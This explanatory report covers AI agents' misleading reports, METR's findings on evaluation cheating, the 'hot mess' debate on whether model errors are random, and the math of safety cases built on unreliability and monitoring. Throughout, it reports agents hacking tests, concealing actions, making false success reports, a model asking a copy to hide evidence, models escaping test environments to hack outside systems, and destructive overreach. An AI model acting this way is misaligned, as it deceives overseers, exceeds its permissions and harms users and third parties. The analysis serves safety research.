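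If the lapses are training faults, developers should be able to reduce them. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 within days of the essay and said the model had improved on many of the behaviours. One commenter tried it and agreed it was better at finishing its work. Automatic checking is also feasible where a log exists. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares reports with logs. It scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure (macro-F1), about 13 points more than a simple request to find false claims.

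But an improved score on a fixed set of tasks may mean little if the behaviour moves to harder ones. Greenblatt notes that Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to, a rate similar to earlier models'. Five months after his essay, Opus 5 and Fable 5 gave misleading reports in Smyth and colleagues' tests.

Some work also has no log that people could check to see whether it is good. One commenter points out that a strategy memo nobody can judge today may be easy to judge in six months. But people may disagree for years about the quality of a research agenda.

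Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, suggests that inability may turn out to be the more dangerous problem. Users can often notice when a model is not trying. If developers fix that, models may try hard at safety research and still produce wrong answers that look right to people and to the models themselves.

### METR's findings on cheating

The most extensive outside evidence on cheating comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. METR mainly examined whether agents could run inside AI companies without permission, but also whether they would try to do harmful things. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw written reasoning.

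METR found that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to. It knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. METR reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on its longest tasks because the agents had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. It counts a model as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. The 16% figure does not measure how often agents cheat in everyday use.

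METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its permitted scope and concealed something. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

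The catalogue cannot show how common such incidents are. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but included only the 18 incidents it considered most interesting. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, a number that may reflect how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. METR says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report. Companies could also leave the assessment without public notice, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its conclusions.

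Inability does not explain most of this cheating well, because finding and exploiting a fault in a test takes skill. But an agent may still cheat because it cannot do the task honestly, so limited ability can lead to misaligned behaviour. METR believes that an evaluation's prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

### What the lapses imply for future models

Developers have strong reasons to prevent false reports, which annoy customers and waste the developers' own time. Models still make false reports, which is good evidence that training does not reliably produce the behaviour developers want. If the next generation of models is trained similarly, it may have the same problem in a form that is harder to notice.

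This matters for plans to use AI for safety research. Greenblatt expects companies to hand over much of that research to AI, and it includes many questions whose answers are hard to check. He calls the likely result "Slopolis", where very capable models still produce poor work that looks good. A deference argument, which relies on AI advisers' judgement, would then be unsound.

Evidence that training is imprecise does not show which goals a model has acquired. A model with a hidden, stable goal would have reason to do its ordinary work well and avoid attention. It would gain little by inventing a test result that the developer can disprove by opening the log. Clumsy lapses are about as likely whether or not a model has such a goal, so they are poor evidence either way.

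When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it found some reassurance in the fact that overt cheating had been detected, because this suggested that OpenAI would probably also catch worse tendencies. It credited OpenAI's monitoring and its practice of not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training would put pressure on the model to hide its intentions. But METR could become more worried if future models show far fewer faults, because they may have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI has already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

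A fall in false reports will therefore be more reassuring if developers can explain what caused it. Grading reports against complete logs rewards accuracy directly, but penalising only the lies that a reviewer notices could also teach a model to tell lies that are harder to notice.

One commenter in the discussion doubts that sloppy agents could take over, since a conspiracy whose members only pretend to work would fail. Greenblatt answers that this depends on why the agents are sloppy. If they lack the ability to do better, the same weakness would spoil their plans. If they could do better but training has directed their effort elsewhere, they might be careful when pursuing something they had learned to value. He places today's models somewhere between these two cases, and notes that they already try extremely hard on difficult tasks when success is easy to check.

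## Whether errors become random or systematic as models improve

Sloppy agents would be less of a threat if their mistakes had no consistent direction. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a researcher at Google, conjectured that more intelligent systems fail in this way. His "hot mess" theory is that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He was objecting to the usual story of catastrophe from misaligned AI, which assumes that a superintelligent system would pursue a single goal relentlessly. He argued that people, the most intelligent creatures known, have shifting and conflicting goals and often undermine themselves.

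He tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists he knew, all of whom had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up a list of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked the entries by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Among living creatures, institutions and AI models alike, entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

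The survey measures opinion, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. Its question also combined properties that can occur separately, such as having one fixed goal and not undermining oneself. A large company, for example, may have dozens of goals without its departments working against each other. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested that people may find a crow less coherent than a sea anemone only because they understand fewer of the crow's actions.

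He also pointed out that a system can become less coherent and more effective at the same time. If its capability rises tenfold while the share of that capability it applies coherently falls from 80% to 40%, the system becomes five times as effective. For a similar reason, Jakub suggests in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that it is more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its environment than how coherent it is.

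### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, a group that includes Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave AI models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance is the spread of its answers around that average. Incoherence is variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes have no consistent direction. The researchers compare the first case to consistently pursuing a wrong goal and the second to industrial accidents.

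A question with two options shows how this works. Write the right answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1), and let p be the probability that the model is right. Its average answer is then (p, 1 − p). Under squared error:

- the error is 2(1 − p), because a wrong answer lies at a squared distance of 2 from the right one
- the squared bias is (1 − p)² + (1 − p)², or 2(1 − p)²
- the variance is the remainder, 2p(1 − p)

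Dividing the variance by the error gives an incoherence of p. On a question like this, a model's incoherence is simply its accuracy. A model that is right 99% of the time has an incoherence of 0.99, although it makes only one mistake in 100 tries. A model that is wrong 99% of the time has an incoherence of 0.01. (If the model is always right, there is no error to divide and the score is undefined.)

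Hägele and colleagues calculate a model's incoherence on a set of questions by adding up the variance and dividing it by the total error. When each question has two options, incoherence is the chance that, for a mistake picked at random, the model would get the same question right on another try.

### Which definition each experiment uses

Not all of the experiments measure error in this way.

| Experiment | Measure of error | Source of the variation |
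|---|---|---|
| Science and general-knowledge questions (GPQA and MMLU) | Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the right answer | Random word choice, and different example questions in the prompt |
| Multiple-choice questions about AI safety | KL divergence from the answer labelled as aligned | Random word choice |
| Open-ended questions about AI safety | None, only the spread of the answers' meanings | Random word choice |
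| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench) | Squared error over the unit tests | Repeated runs |
| Averaging several answers to GPQA questions | Squared error | Different groups of answers |
| Small models trained from scratch | Squared distance from the target | Different starting points |
| The 2023 survey | None, only the coherence rankings in reverse | Different raters |

The bug-fixing experiment is closest to the two-option calculation because a program either passes or fails each unit test, so the incoherence on one test equals the share of runs that pass it. The small models trained from scratch are furthest from that calculation. They make no random choices, so the same starting point always leads to the same result, and their "variance" is across situations rather than across repeated runs.

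KL divergence penalises confident wrong answers very heavily, which distorts the score when a model answers with a single letter. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, ran the original scoring code on invented answers. A model that was right on 8 of 9 tries scored 1.000, the maximum incoherence. A model that gave the same wrong answer on 8 of 9 tries scored 0.125. Their approximate formula gives these scores for a two-option question:

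| Share of tries that are right | Incoherence under squared error | Incoherence under KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.60 | About 1 |
| 90% | 0.90 | About 1 |

Under KL divergence, a model whose most common answer is right counts as almost completely incoherent, even if it rarely gives any other answer. This affects the comparison of model sizes most, because the models in that experiment answered with single letters. For the leading commercial models, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a format in which the model gives a probability for each option. They report similar trends with both formats.

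### Reasoning length, difficulty and size

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open-weight Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

Their most consistent finding was that variance made up more of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer. The same was true of software jobs in which agents took more actions. When an agent failed a unit test on a long job, it was more likely to have passed that test on other runs. In one extreme example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every try when the researchers asked it about being disconnected.

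Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The half with longer reasoning had much higher incoherence but similar accuracy.

This check still doesn't show that long reasoning causes incoherence. One critic suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the options look plausible than a short one, which would be a property of the question and not of the model. In the closest thing to a direct test, the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, which control how long they may think, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This result is a reason to doubt that length alone causes incoherence, although a larger budget may also give a model more opportunity to correct itself.

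The findings on model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were less incoherent on the easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, although the researchers call the latter trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

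In a more controlled test, Hägele and colleagues trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate a simple optimiser, which moves a point step by step towards the bottom of a bowl-shaped function. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. As models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, and the researchers infer that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

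Critics object that the smaller models' bias came from a lack of ability. A model that cannot compute the next step may end up far from the target without having learned a different target. The largest model in the experiment is also more than 6,000 times smaller than the largest Qwen3 model, and it learned one narrow task. The experiment shows that variance can become the larger part of the error as models grow, but it is weak evidence that this will happen in systems that people use.

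### Whether larger models contradict themselves more

A rise in incoherence does not mean that a model has become less consistent. Here are two invented models, each answering ten questions with two options:

| Model | Always wrong | Right 80% of the time | Always right | Average number of mistakes | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 5 questions | 5 questions | None | 6 | 0.13 |
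| Larger | None | 5 questions | 5 questions | 1 | 0.80 |

The two models change their answers equally often, but the larger one's incoherence is six times as high because it avoids the mistakes that the smaller one makes every time.

Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone could produce the trend with model size. They applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model fails a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest models in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The results were the same on GPQA. Hägele and colleagues found similar trends with squared error and KL divergence, but this does not answer the objection, because incoherence under squared error also tends to rise with accuracy.

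This evidence suggests that larger models answer exam questions more consistently, although variance makes up a larger share of their smaller total error. This is compatible with the Princeton finding that larger models are often no more consistent as agents, because an early difference between runs can change the rest of a long task.

Graham and colleagues also looked for outright contradictions. A coherent agent may give different answers to the same question if the question is ambiguous or the agent has no preference, so they wrote 175 clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, such as whether to drive after four beers. They put each question to a model 20 times, and another AI model grouped the answers into incompatible positions. Across sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, the effective number of positions averaged 1.06 per question. The researchers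 designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, so a good result does not prove that a model is coherent.

Models that researchers had retrained on narrow bad examples did much worse. The researchers asked one model trained to write insecure code to describe itself, and its 20 answers described five incompatible identities. Safety researchers use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI. These models show that a model can behave badly without pursuing a stable goal, but Graham and colleagues doubt that they reveal much about coherent misalignment. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored coherence in the two cases where they tried it.

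### What the technical term leaves out

A model can be incoherent in the ordinary sense, with beliefs or actions that don't fit together, and still score close to 0 on this measure. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) reports that two current models, gpt-6.1-sol and grok-4.7, gave estimates for small census areas that did not add up to their estimates for the larger areas containing them. Averaging repeated answers did not solve the problem. The researchers also simulated models that were consistent apart from the same amount of random variation, and no simulation produced an error as large as the real one. The contradiction is stable from run to run, so Hägele and colleagues' method would count it as bias.

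The reverse can also happen, when behaviour varies between runs but is purposeful within each one. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise. If staying within the rules counts as the right answer, the two-option formula gives an incoherence of 34/43, or 0.79, which would make the failures look mostly random. But CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* describes a model that created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. To do that, a model has to pursue an aim over several steps, even if it does so in only a minority of runs.

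Bias is also a poor measure of misalignment. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a misconception rather than a wrong goal, but its bias score would be the same either way. Telling the two apart requires behavioural tests, such as asking the model directly about its work.

Another critic argues that the measure combines several kinds of failure that need different remedies. An agent may lose track of a safety instruction it read thousands of words earlier, never look for the information that would have revealed a danger, or understand the situation and still choose badly. The critic proposes repeating the failed runs with the instruction restated just before the decision, and then with an explicit chance to ask for more information. Failures that persist after both changes would point to a problem with the model's values. The critic expects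 that most failures happen because the agent loses track of the instruction, but has not run the experiment.

### Sohl-Dickstein's replies

Hägele and colleagues accepted part of the criticism and renamed their measure from "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in the revised paper. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy writing in the accompanying blog post. He stressed that the measure concerns only the make-up of a model's errors, not how many it makes or how consistent its successes are.

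He defended the main conclusions. He said that the relationship between model size and the randomness of errors is complicated, but that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less random, and that the relationship with task length is very robust. More capable models will take on longer tasks, so he expects their errors to be more random overall. Graham and colleagues' re-measurement weakens this argument less than it would weaken a claim about size alone, because the argument rests mainly on task length. But it assumes that long tasks will be as hard for future models as they were for the models of 2025.

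A critic asked why a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 should reassure anyone, since it would be both extremely capable and extremely "incoherent". Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would be a much better position, because any goal the model pursued without being trained to would probably differ between copies and change over time. He made an exception for models whose training had directly rewarded a harmful goal.

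Critics also complained that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, meaning models that behave well until they can safely do otherwise. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer fits the framework, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want and would therefore have high bias. That is correct by definition, but a schemer that behaves well during testing makes no deliberate errors there, so an evaluator would find only its ordinary mistakes and might conclude that its errors are random.

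They also disagreed about how hard it is to build a system that pursues a goal consistently. Hägele and colleagues argue that such systems are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems. A critic replied that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet training produces those. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said his point was that every such property takes work. He thinks AI companies work hard to reduce total error but put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. However, the companies train agents to complete longer and longer tasks, which requires the agents to keep to a goal.

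This dispute stems from a disagreement about evidence. Sohl-Dickstein trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligent systems, because trends in AI performance have often continued from tiny models to very large ones. His critics doubt that a trend in exam errors is evidence about the goals of a system far more capable than people.

### Accidents or the pursuit of goals

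Hägele and colleagues present their results as one piece of evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI coherently pursuing goals it wasn't trained to pursue. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

If training produced highly competent models with the wrong goals, their failures should be consistent, because a competent agent can reliably achieve its goals. Failures that vary from run to run are some evidence against that picture, but even a defender of the paper who makes this argument calls the evidence extremely weak. Exam questions and software bugs have known answers that developers train models to find, and a hidden goal would be unlikely to show up there.

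The results do not reduce the concern about goals that training rewards by mistake. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two gaps, one between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the other between that objective and what the developers intended. More capable models should close the first gap but not the second. If developers reward convincing reports instead of accurate ones, a better model will produce convincing reports more consistently. The researchers believe the second gap was not meaningful in their own tasks, but they worry that where it is, it would come to dominate the error. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score its work.

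How much harm to expect also depends on the total number of errors, which incoherence leaves out. In this invented example, a newer model makes a tenth as many mistakes as an older one:

| Model | Mistakes per million tasks | Incoherence | Random mistakes | Systematic mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| Newer | 100 | 0.9 | 90 | 10 |

The newer model is safer on both counts, although its incoherence has almost doubled. If people then use it for twenty times as many tasks, random mistakes rise from 500 to 1,800 while systematic ones fall from 500 to 200. Accidents then become the larger problem because of wider use, not because the model has become more erratic. The remaining systematic mistakes may also be common to many systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely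 to choose the same wrong answer if both are accurate overall.

Random variation between runs is a reason to worry less about conspiracies that need many copies of a model to cooperate over a long time, but it is much less reassuring about a cyberattack that takes a single run. Suppose each copy has a 9 in 43 chance of breaking the rules, as in the Mythos 5 runs, and the copies act independently. A plan that needs ten copies to break the rules together would succeed about once in six million attempts. But if one copy can do the damage alone, there is a 90% chance that at least one of ten will try. These figures may not hold for copies that can communicate, because they may not act independently.

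## How unreliability can support a claim that a system is safe

A plan that needs many copies of a model to cooperate is likely to fail, and so is a plan with many steps if the model often gets steps wrong. A developer can build a safety argument on this:

1. The harm takes many steps.
2. The system often makes mistakes on steps like these, and a mistake usually ruins the attempt.
3. People notice the failed attempts.
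4. They respond before an attempt succeeds, for instance by withdrawing the system or cutting back its access.

In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic expected that a model attempting complex sabotage would fail visibly often enough for the company to notice. A handful of clear cases could then lead Anthropic to remove the model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely.

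Only the first two steps belong to an inability argument, which has to hold even if nobody is monitoring the model. Noticing and responding are safeguards, which belong to a control argument. A developer can lose these safeguards even if the model stays the same, for example if a customer runs it where nobody reads the logs. The inability argument also assumes that the model's mistakes reflect a real limit on its abilities rather than poor elicitation or sandbagging.

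### Twenty steps at 95% each

Suppose the harm takes 20 steps and the system gets each one right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and the system cannot repair a mistake, its chance of completing the plan is:

0.95^20 = 0.36

A system that looks dependable on any single step will therefore fail at the whole plan almost two times in three. But the remaining 36% chance of catastrophe is far too high. Lowering it to 1% would require a plan of 90 steps or a success rate per step of only 79%.

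The result depends heavily on whether the system can recover from mistakes. If it corrects half of them, its failure rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5%, and its chance of finishing rises to 60%. If it gets a second try at every failed step, with the same 95% chance of success, it finishes 95% of the time. A developer therefore has to measure how often the system recovers from mistakes as well as how often it makes them.

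The number of steps is also uncertain. A red team may find a route with 20 steps and miss a shorter one. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a five-step route succeeds 77% of the time.

### Repeated attempts

Now suppose the developer shows that the system has only a 1% chance of success per attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 is:

1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95

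At one attempt a day, 300 attempts take about ten months. If 300 copies make one attempt each at the same time, the 300 attempts take only as long as one.

A low success rate protects people only if something limits the number of attempts. Each attempt may cost a lot of money, the opportunity may arise only once, or people may step in after a failure. Anthropic thinks Claude Mythos Preview might succeed in Anthropic's sabotage scenarios if it could keep retrying, so for a model like this, the argument depends mostly on people noticing the failures.

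Repetition matters less if the same obstacle defeats every attempt. If the system can break into 1% of companies and has no chance against the others, 300 attempts on one randomly chosen company have only a 1% chance of success. But one attempt on each of 300 randomly chosen companies has a 95% chance of getting into at least one. The low rate may reassure a single company, but it should not reassure a developer whose model can reach all of them.

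### How many failures people notice

An attempt can end in three ways. It succeeds with probability p. It fails and someone notices with probability (1 − p)d, where d is the share of failures that people notice. Otherwise it fails unnoticed, and the system can try again.

Suppose there is no limit on the number of attempts, and the first failure that someone notices puts a stop to them. Let H be the chance that the harm happens before then. After an unnoticed failure the situation is the same as at the start, so:

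H = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)H

Solving for H gives:

H = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.01, the chance of harm before discovery is about 2% if people notice half the failures, and about 50% if they notice one in a hundred. The system is equally unreliable in both cases, so unreliability protects people only where someone notices the failures.

| Share of failures that people notice (d) | Chance of harm first if p = 0.1% | If p = 1% | If p = 10% |
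|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 13.6% | 0.7% | 7% | 45% |
| 5% | 2% | 17% | 69% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 92% |

Noticing failures can't reduce the chance of harm below p, because the first attempt may succeed. If a system keeps trying the 20-step plan, which has a 36% chance of success, and people notice half of the failures, it has a 53% chance of causing harm before they notice one.

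Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who worked with a coding agent and approved or refused its commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and adding the testers' refusals would have stopped only six more commands.

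These testers were refusing commands before they ran, which also stops attempts that would have succeeded. If 1% of attempts would succeed, blocking 13.6% of attempts in advance leaves a 6% chance of harm, compared with 7% when the same share of failures is noticed afterwards. At a detection rate of 89%, blocking in advance lowers the chance of harm from 1.1% to 0.12%.

The study is limited evidence about real use. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so people may be more careful at work than the testers were. Less obvious dangers may also be harder to catch than the commands in the study. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

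### How quickly people respond

The formula assumes that people act on the first failure they notice, but an organisation may want more evidence. If it waits for m noticed failures, the chance of harm before it acts is 1 − (1 − H)^m. If the system succeeds in 1% of attempts and people notice half of its failures, waiting for five noticed failures instead of one raises the chance of harm from 2% to about 10%. If people notice only one failure in a hundred, the chance rises from 50% to 97%. Any delay between deciding to restrict the system and restricting it adds to the risk. If the system can make another 20 attempts in that time, it has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once.

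Discovering an incident can take far longer than responding to it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached the internet, as it describes in its account of them. The earliest dated from April, according to PBS.

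In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs that its first search had missed. Anthropic says in its later assessment that the models never tried to hide evidence of their actions. In one of the incidents, 15 outside systems installed a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded. Anthropic had the evidence in its stored transcripts but did not find it until the July review.

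Incidents this rare are hard to find by sampling. The first three incidents came from six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six.

Hugging Face used its own AI models to detect the intrusion by OpenAI's models, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). The target of an attack can therefore notice what the developer misses, though a developer cannot assume that every target has such defences.

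Responding quickly is of limited use if a problem takes weeks to discover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's access controls that stayed open for several weeks, although the company contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it. A safety case that includes only the response time would leave out most of the period in which harm could occur.

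### Harms that the argument does not cover

If a harm takes only one action, mistakes can't add up. In its report on Opus 4, Anthropic treated unreliability as weaker evidence of safety for such actions than for long plans. Of the nine risk pathways it examined, it was least able to rule out a leak of company secrets, which takes little skill or sustained effort.

A single command can also do a lot of damage. Anthropic's automated check once stopped an agent from ending processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs). Together with deletions the agent had queued, this would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, chose a role with full administrative control.

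In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 agent actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 actions, a few of which may matter a great deal.

Harm can also build up from many small actions, each of which succeeds or fails separately. If a system has a 50% chance of succeeding at each step of a 20-step plan, it will complete the plan about once in a million attempts. If it instead tries 20 separate harmful acts with the same success rate, about ten will succeed, so unreliability only halves the harm.

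A system that takes many harmful actions should also give people many chances to notice. If they notice 5% of harmful actions, the chance that 100 all pass unnoticed is 0.6%. But someone who notices one small action may take it for an ordinary mistake, especially if the system makes many. When Anthropic considered whether Opus 4 might deliberately do safety research badly, it rated monitoring as only weak protection. It relied more on evidence that the model had no such aim, and on people still taking part in all critical research work.

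The argument doesn't cover accidents either, but for a different reason. It assumes that mistakes ruin harmful plans, but in an accident the mistake causes the harm. For example, a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation, and the model shut down all similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful (described in Anthropic's system card for the model).

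Greater reliability makes accidents less likely per job but makes a deliberate harmful plan more likely to succeed. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% cuts the chance of at least one mistake in an ordinary 20-step job from 64% to 18%. The same change raises the chance of completing a harmful 20-step plan from 36% to 82%. A developer therefore cannot use one reliability figure to show that both risks are low. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview excludes "honest mistakes" and intentional misuse, so its conclusion about sabotage does not cover them.

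Misuse weakens the argument because a person can correct the model's mistakes. If someone follows the 20-step plan with the model's help and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance of finishing rises from 36% to 90%. This person also notices the failures but has no reason to report them, so only the developer, the target or someone else who might intervene can raise d.

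The argument still has some force against misuse by people who can't recognise the model's mistakes. An expert can correct more of those mistakes, but may also need the model less. To cover misuse, a developer therefore has to test people working with the model, including people with the skills a realistic attacker would have.

### Why a more reliable model can cause more failures

The calculations so far hold the number of tasks and the level of supervision fixed. In practice, people give a more reliable model more work and more access, so the total number of failures can rise even as the failure rate falls (the exposure effect).

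Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview probably posed a greater alignment risk than any of its earlier models, even though it called the model its best-aligned so far. The model took reckless or destructive actions unusually rarely, but when it did, the consequences tended to be more dramatic than with less capable models. Anthropic compares it to a careful, skilled mountain guide, who may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice because clients hire the skilled guide for harder climbs in more remote places.

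The system card gives three reasons why greater capability can raise the risk:

- The model can do more damage when it acts on a bad aim or misunderstands a request.
- It often chooses methods that an ordinary user finds harder to follow.
- It works well with less supervision and more access, so users have a reason to watch it less closely.

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of tasks. Suppose an older model fails seriously on one task in 1,000 and does 10,000 tasks, which gives 10 failures. A newer model fails on only one task in 10,000, but people use it for 500,000 tasks, which gives 50 failures, five times as many. If the newer model's wider access also doubles the average damage per failure, the total damage is ten times as high.

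Five times as many minor failures may be acceptable if they come with fifty times as much useful work. The same increase in catastrophes is much harder to justify, because extra work cannot make up for them in the same way.

The share of projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that show signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic's study of coding expertise. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

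These figures fit the exposure effect, but they don't prove that better models caused the change. The longest stretches of independent work grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that growing trust and better software also contributed. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they may be supervising by interrupting the agent instead of approving each step. However, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where a mistake may be harder to spot.

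Greater reliability can therefore weaken the safety argument in two ways. Suppose a better model raises the chance of success at a harmful plan from 1% to 5%, and its users, now used to approving its requests, notice 5% of failures instead of 17%. The chance of harm before discovery then rises from 6% to 51%. An automated check that noticed 89% of failures would bring it back to 6%. In this example, the developer can keep the risk steady only by improving detection by much more than users' attention has declined.

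Wider use also means that each use has to be safer. In the example from Clymer and colleagues, the acceptable risk of catastrophe over a whole period of use is 0.1%. If people use the system a million times in that period, the risk per use has to stay below about one in a billion. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a catastrophe.

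## How published risk reports have cited unreliability since 2025

Anthropic has made versions of this argument in its risk reports, where it estimates how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Each report also includes a claim about what the models cannot do, and that claim has become narrower as the models have improved.

| Report | Models | Claim about the models' limits | Overall risk rating |
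|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of autonomous work | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Limited reliability on complex tasks, and limited ability to reason out of sight or carry out complex long-term plans | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Limits on covert activity and on reliability | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
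| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which Anthropic uses only internally | Unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Low |

The first two ratings are for sabotage, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to make a later catastrophe more likely. By August, Anthropic called much the same danger "misalignment in high-stakes settings".

### Opus 4 and the tens of minutes

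Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for requirements that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. The policy sets out which safeguards Anthropic needs at each level of capability. Anthropic had already decided that Opus 4 was below the level at which the policy would require such a report, so no decision depended on the result.

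Its argument starts from three general claims: Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, it cannot reliably cover its tracks on complex tasks, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same across conversations.

Anthropic supported the claim about unreliability with its published tests of autonomy and hacking, informal testing by its staff and the similar record of earlier models. Opus 4 often made clear errors on longer tasks, even in small software projects, where the company had worked hardest to bring out its abilities. The model got two- and three-digit sums wrong, misunderstood common tools and called functions that do not exist in popular programming libraries. It also tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up.

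Anthropic fairly called mistakes like these a "rough intuitive bound". They do not measure how complicated a plan the model could carry out, since a model that gets a sum wrong might still manage a long plan that involves no sums, or one in which it can check them.

Anthropic nevertheless relied heavily on the claim, both as part of the evidence that Opus 4 could not hide what it had done and as the reason for thinking that fairly simple safeguards would be enough. The company listed the model's limited capabilities as one support for its conclusion, along with the lack of dangerous goals, the similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security. It wrote that substantially weakening any one of these could substantially increase the risk.

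Anthropic judged that the report's argument applied to Opus 4.1 but not to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, two newer models that already had their own system cards. As Anthropic acknowledged, the safety case was therefore already out of date for its newest models when it was published.

### METR's review of the first report

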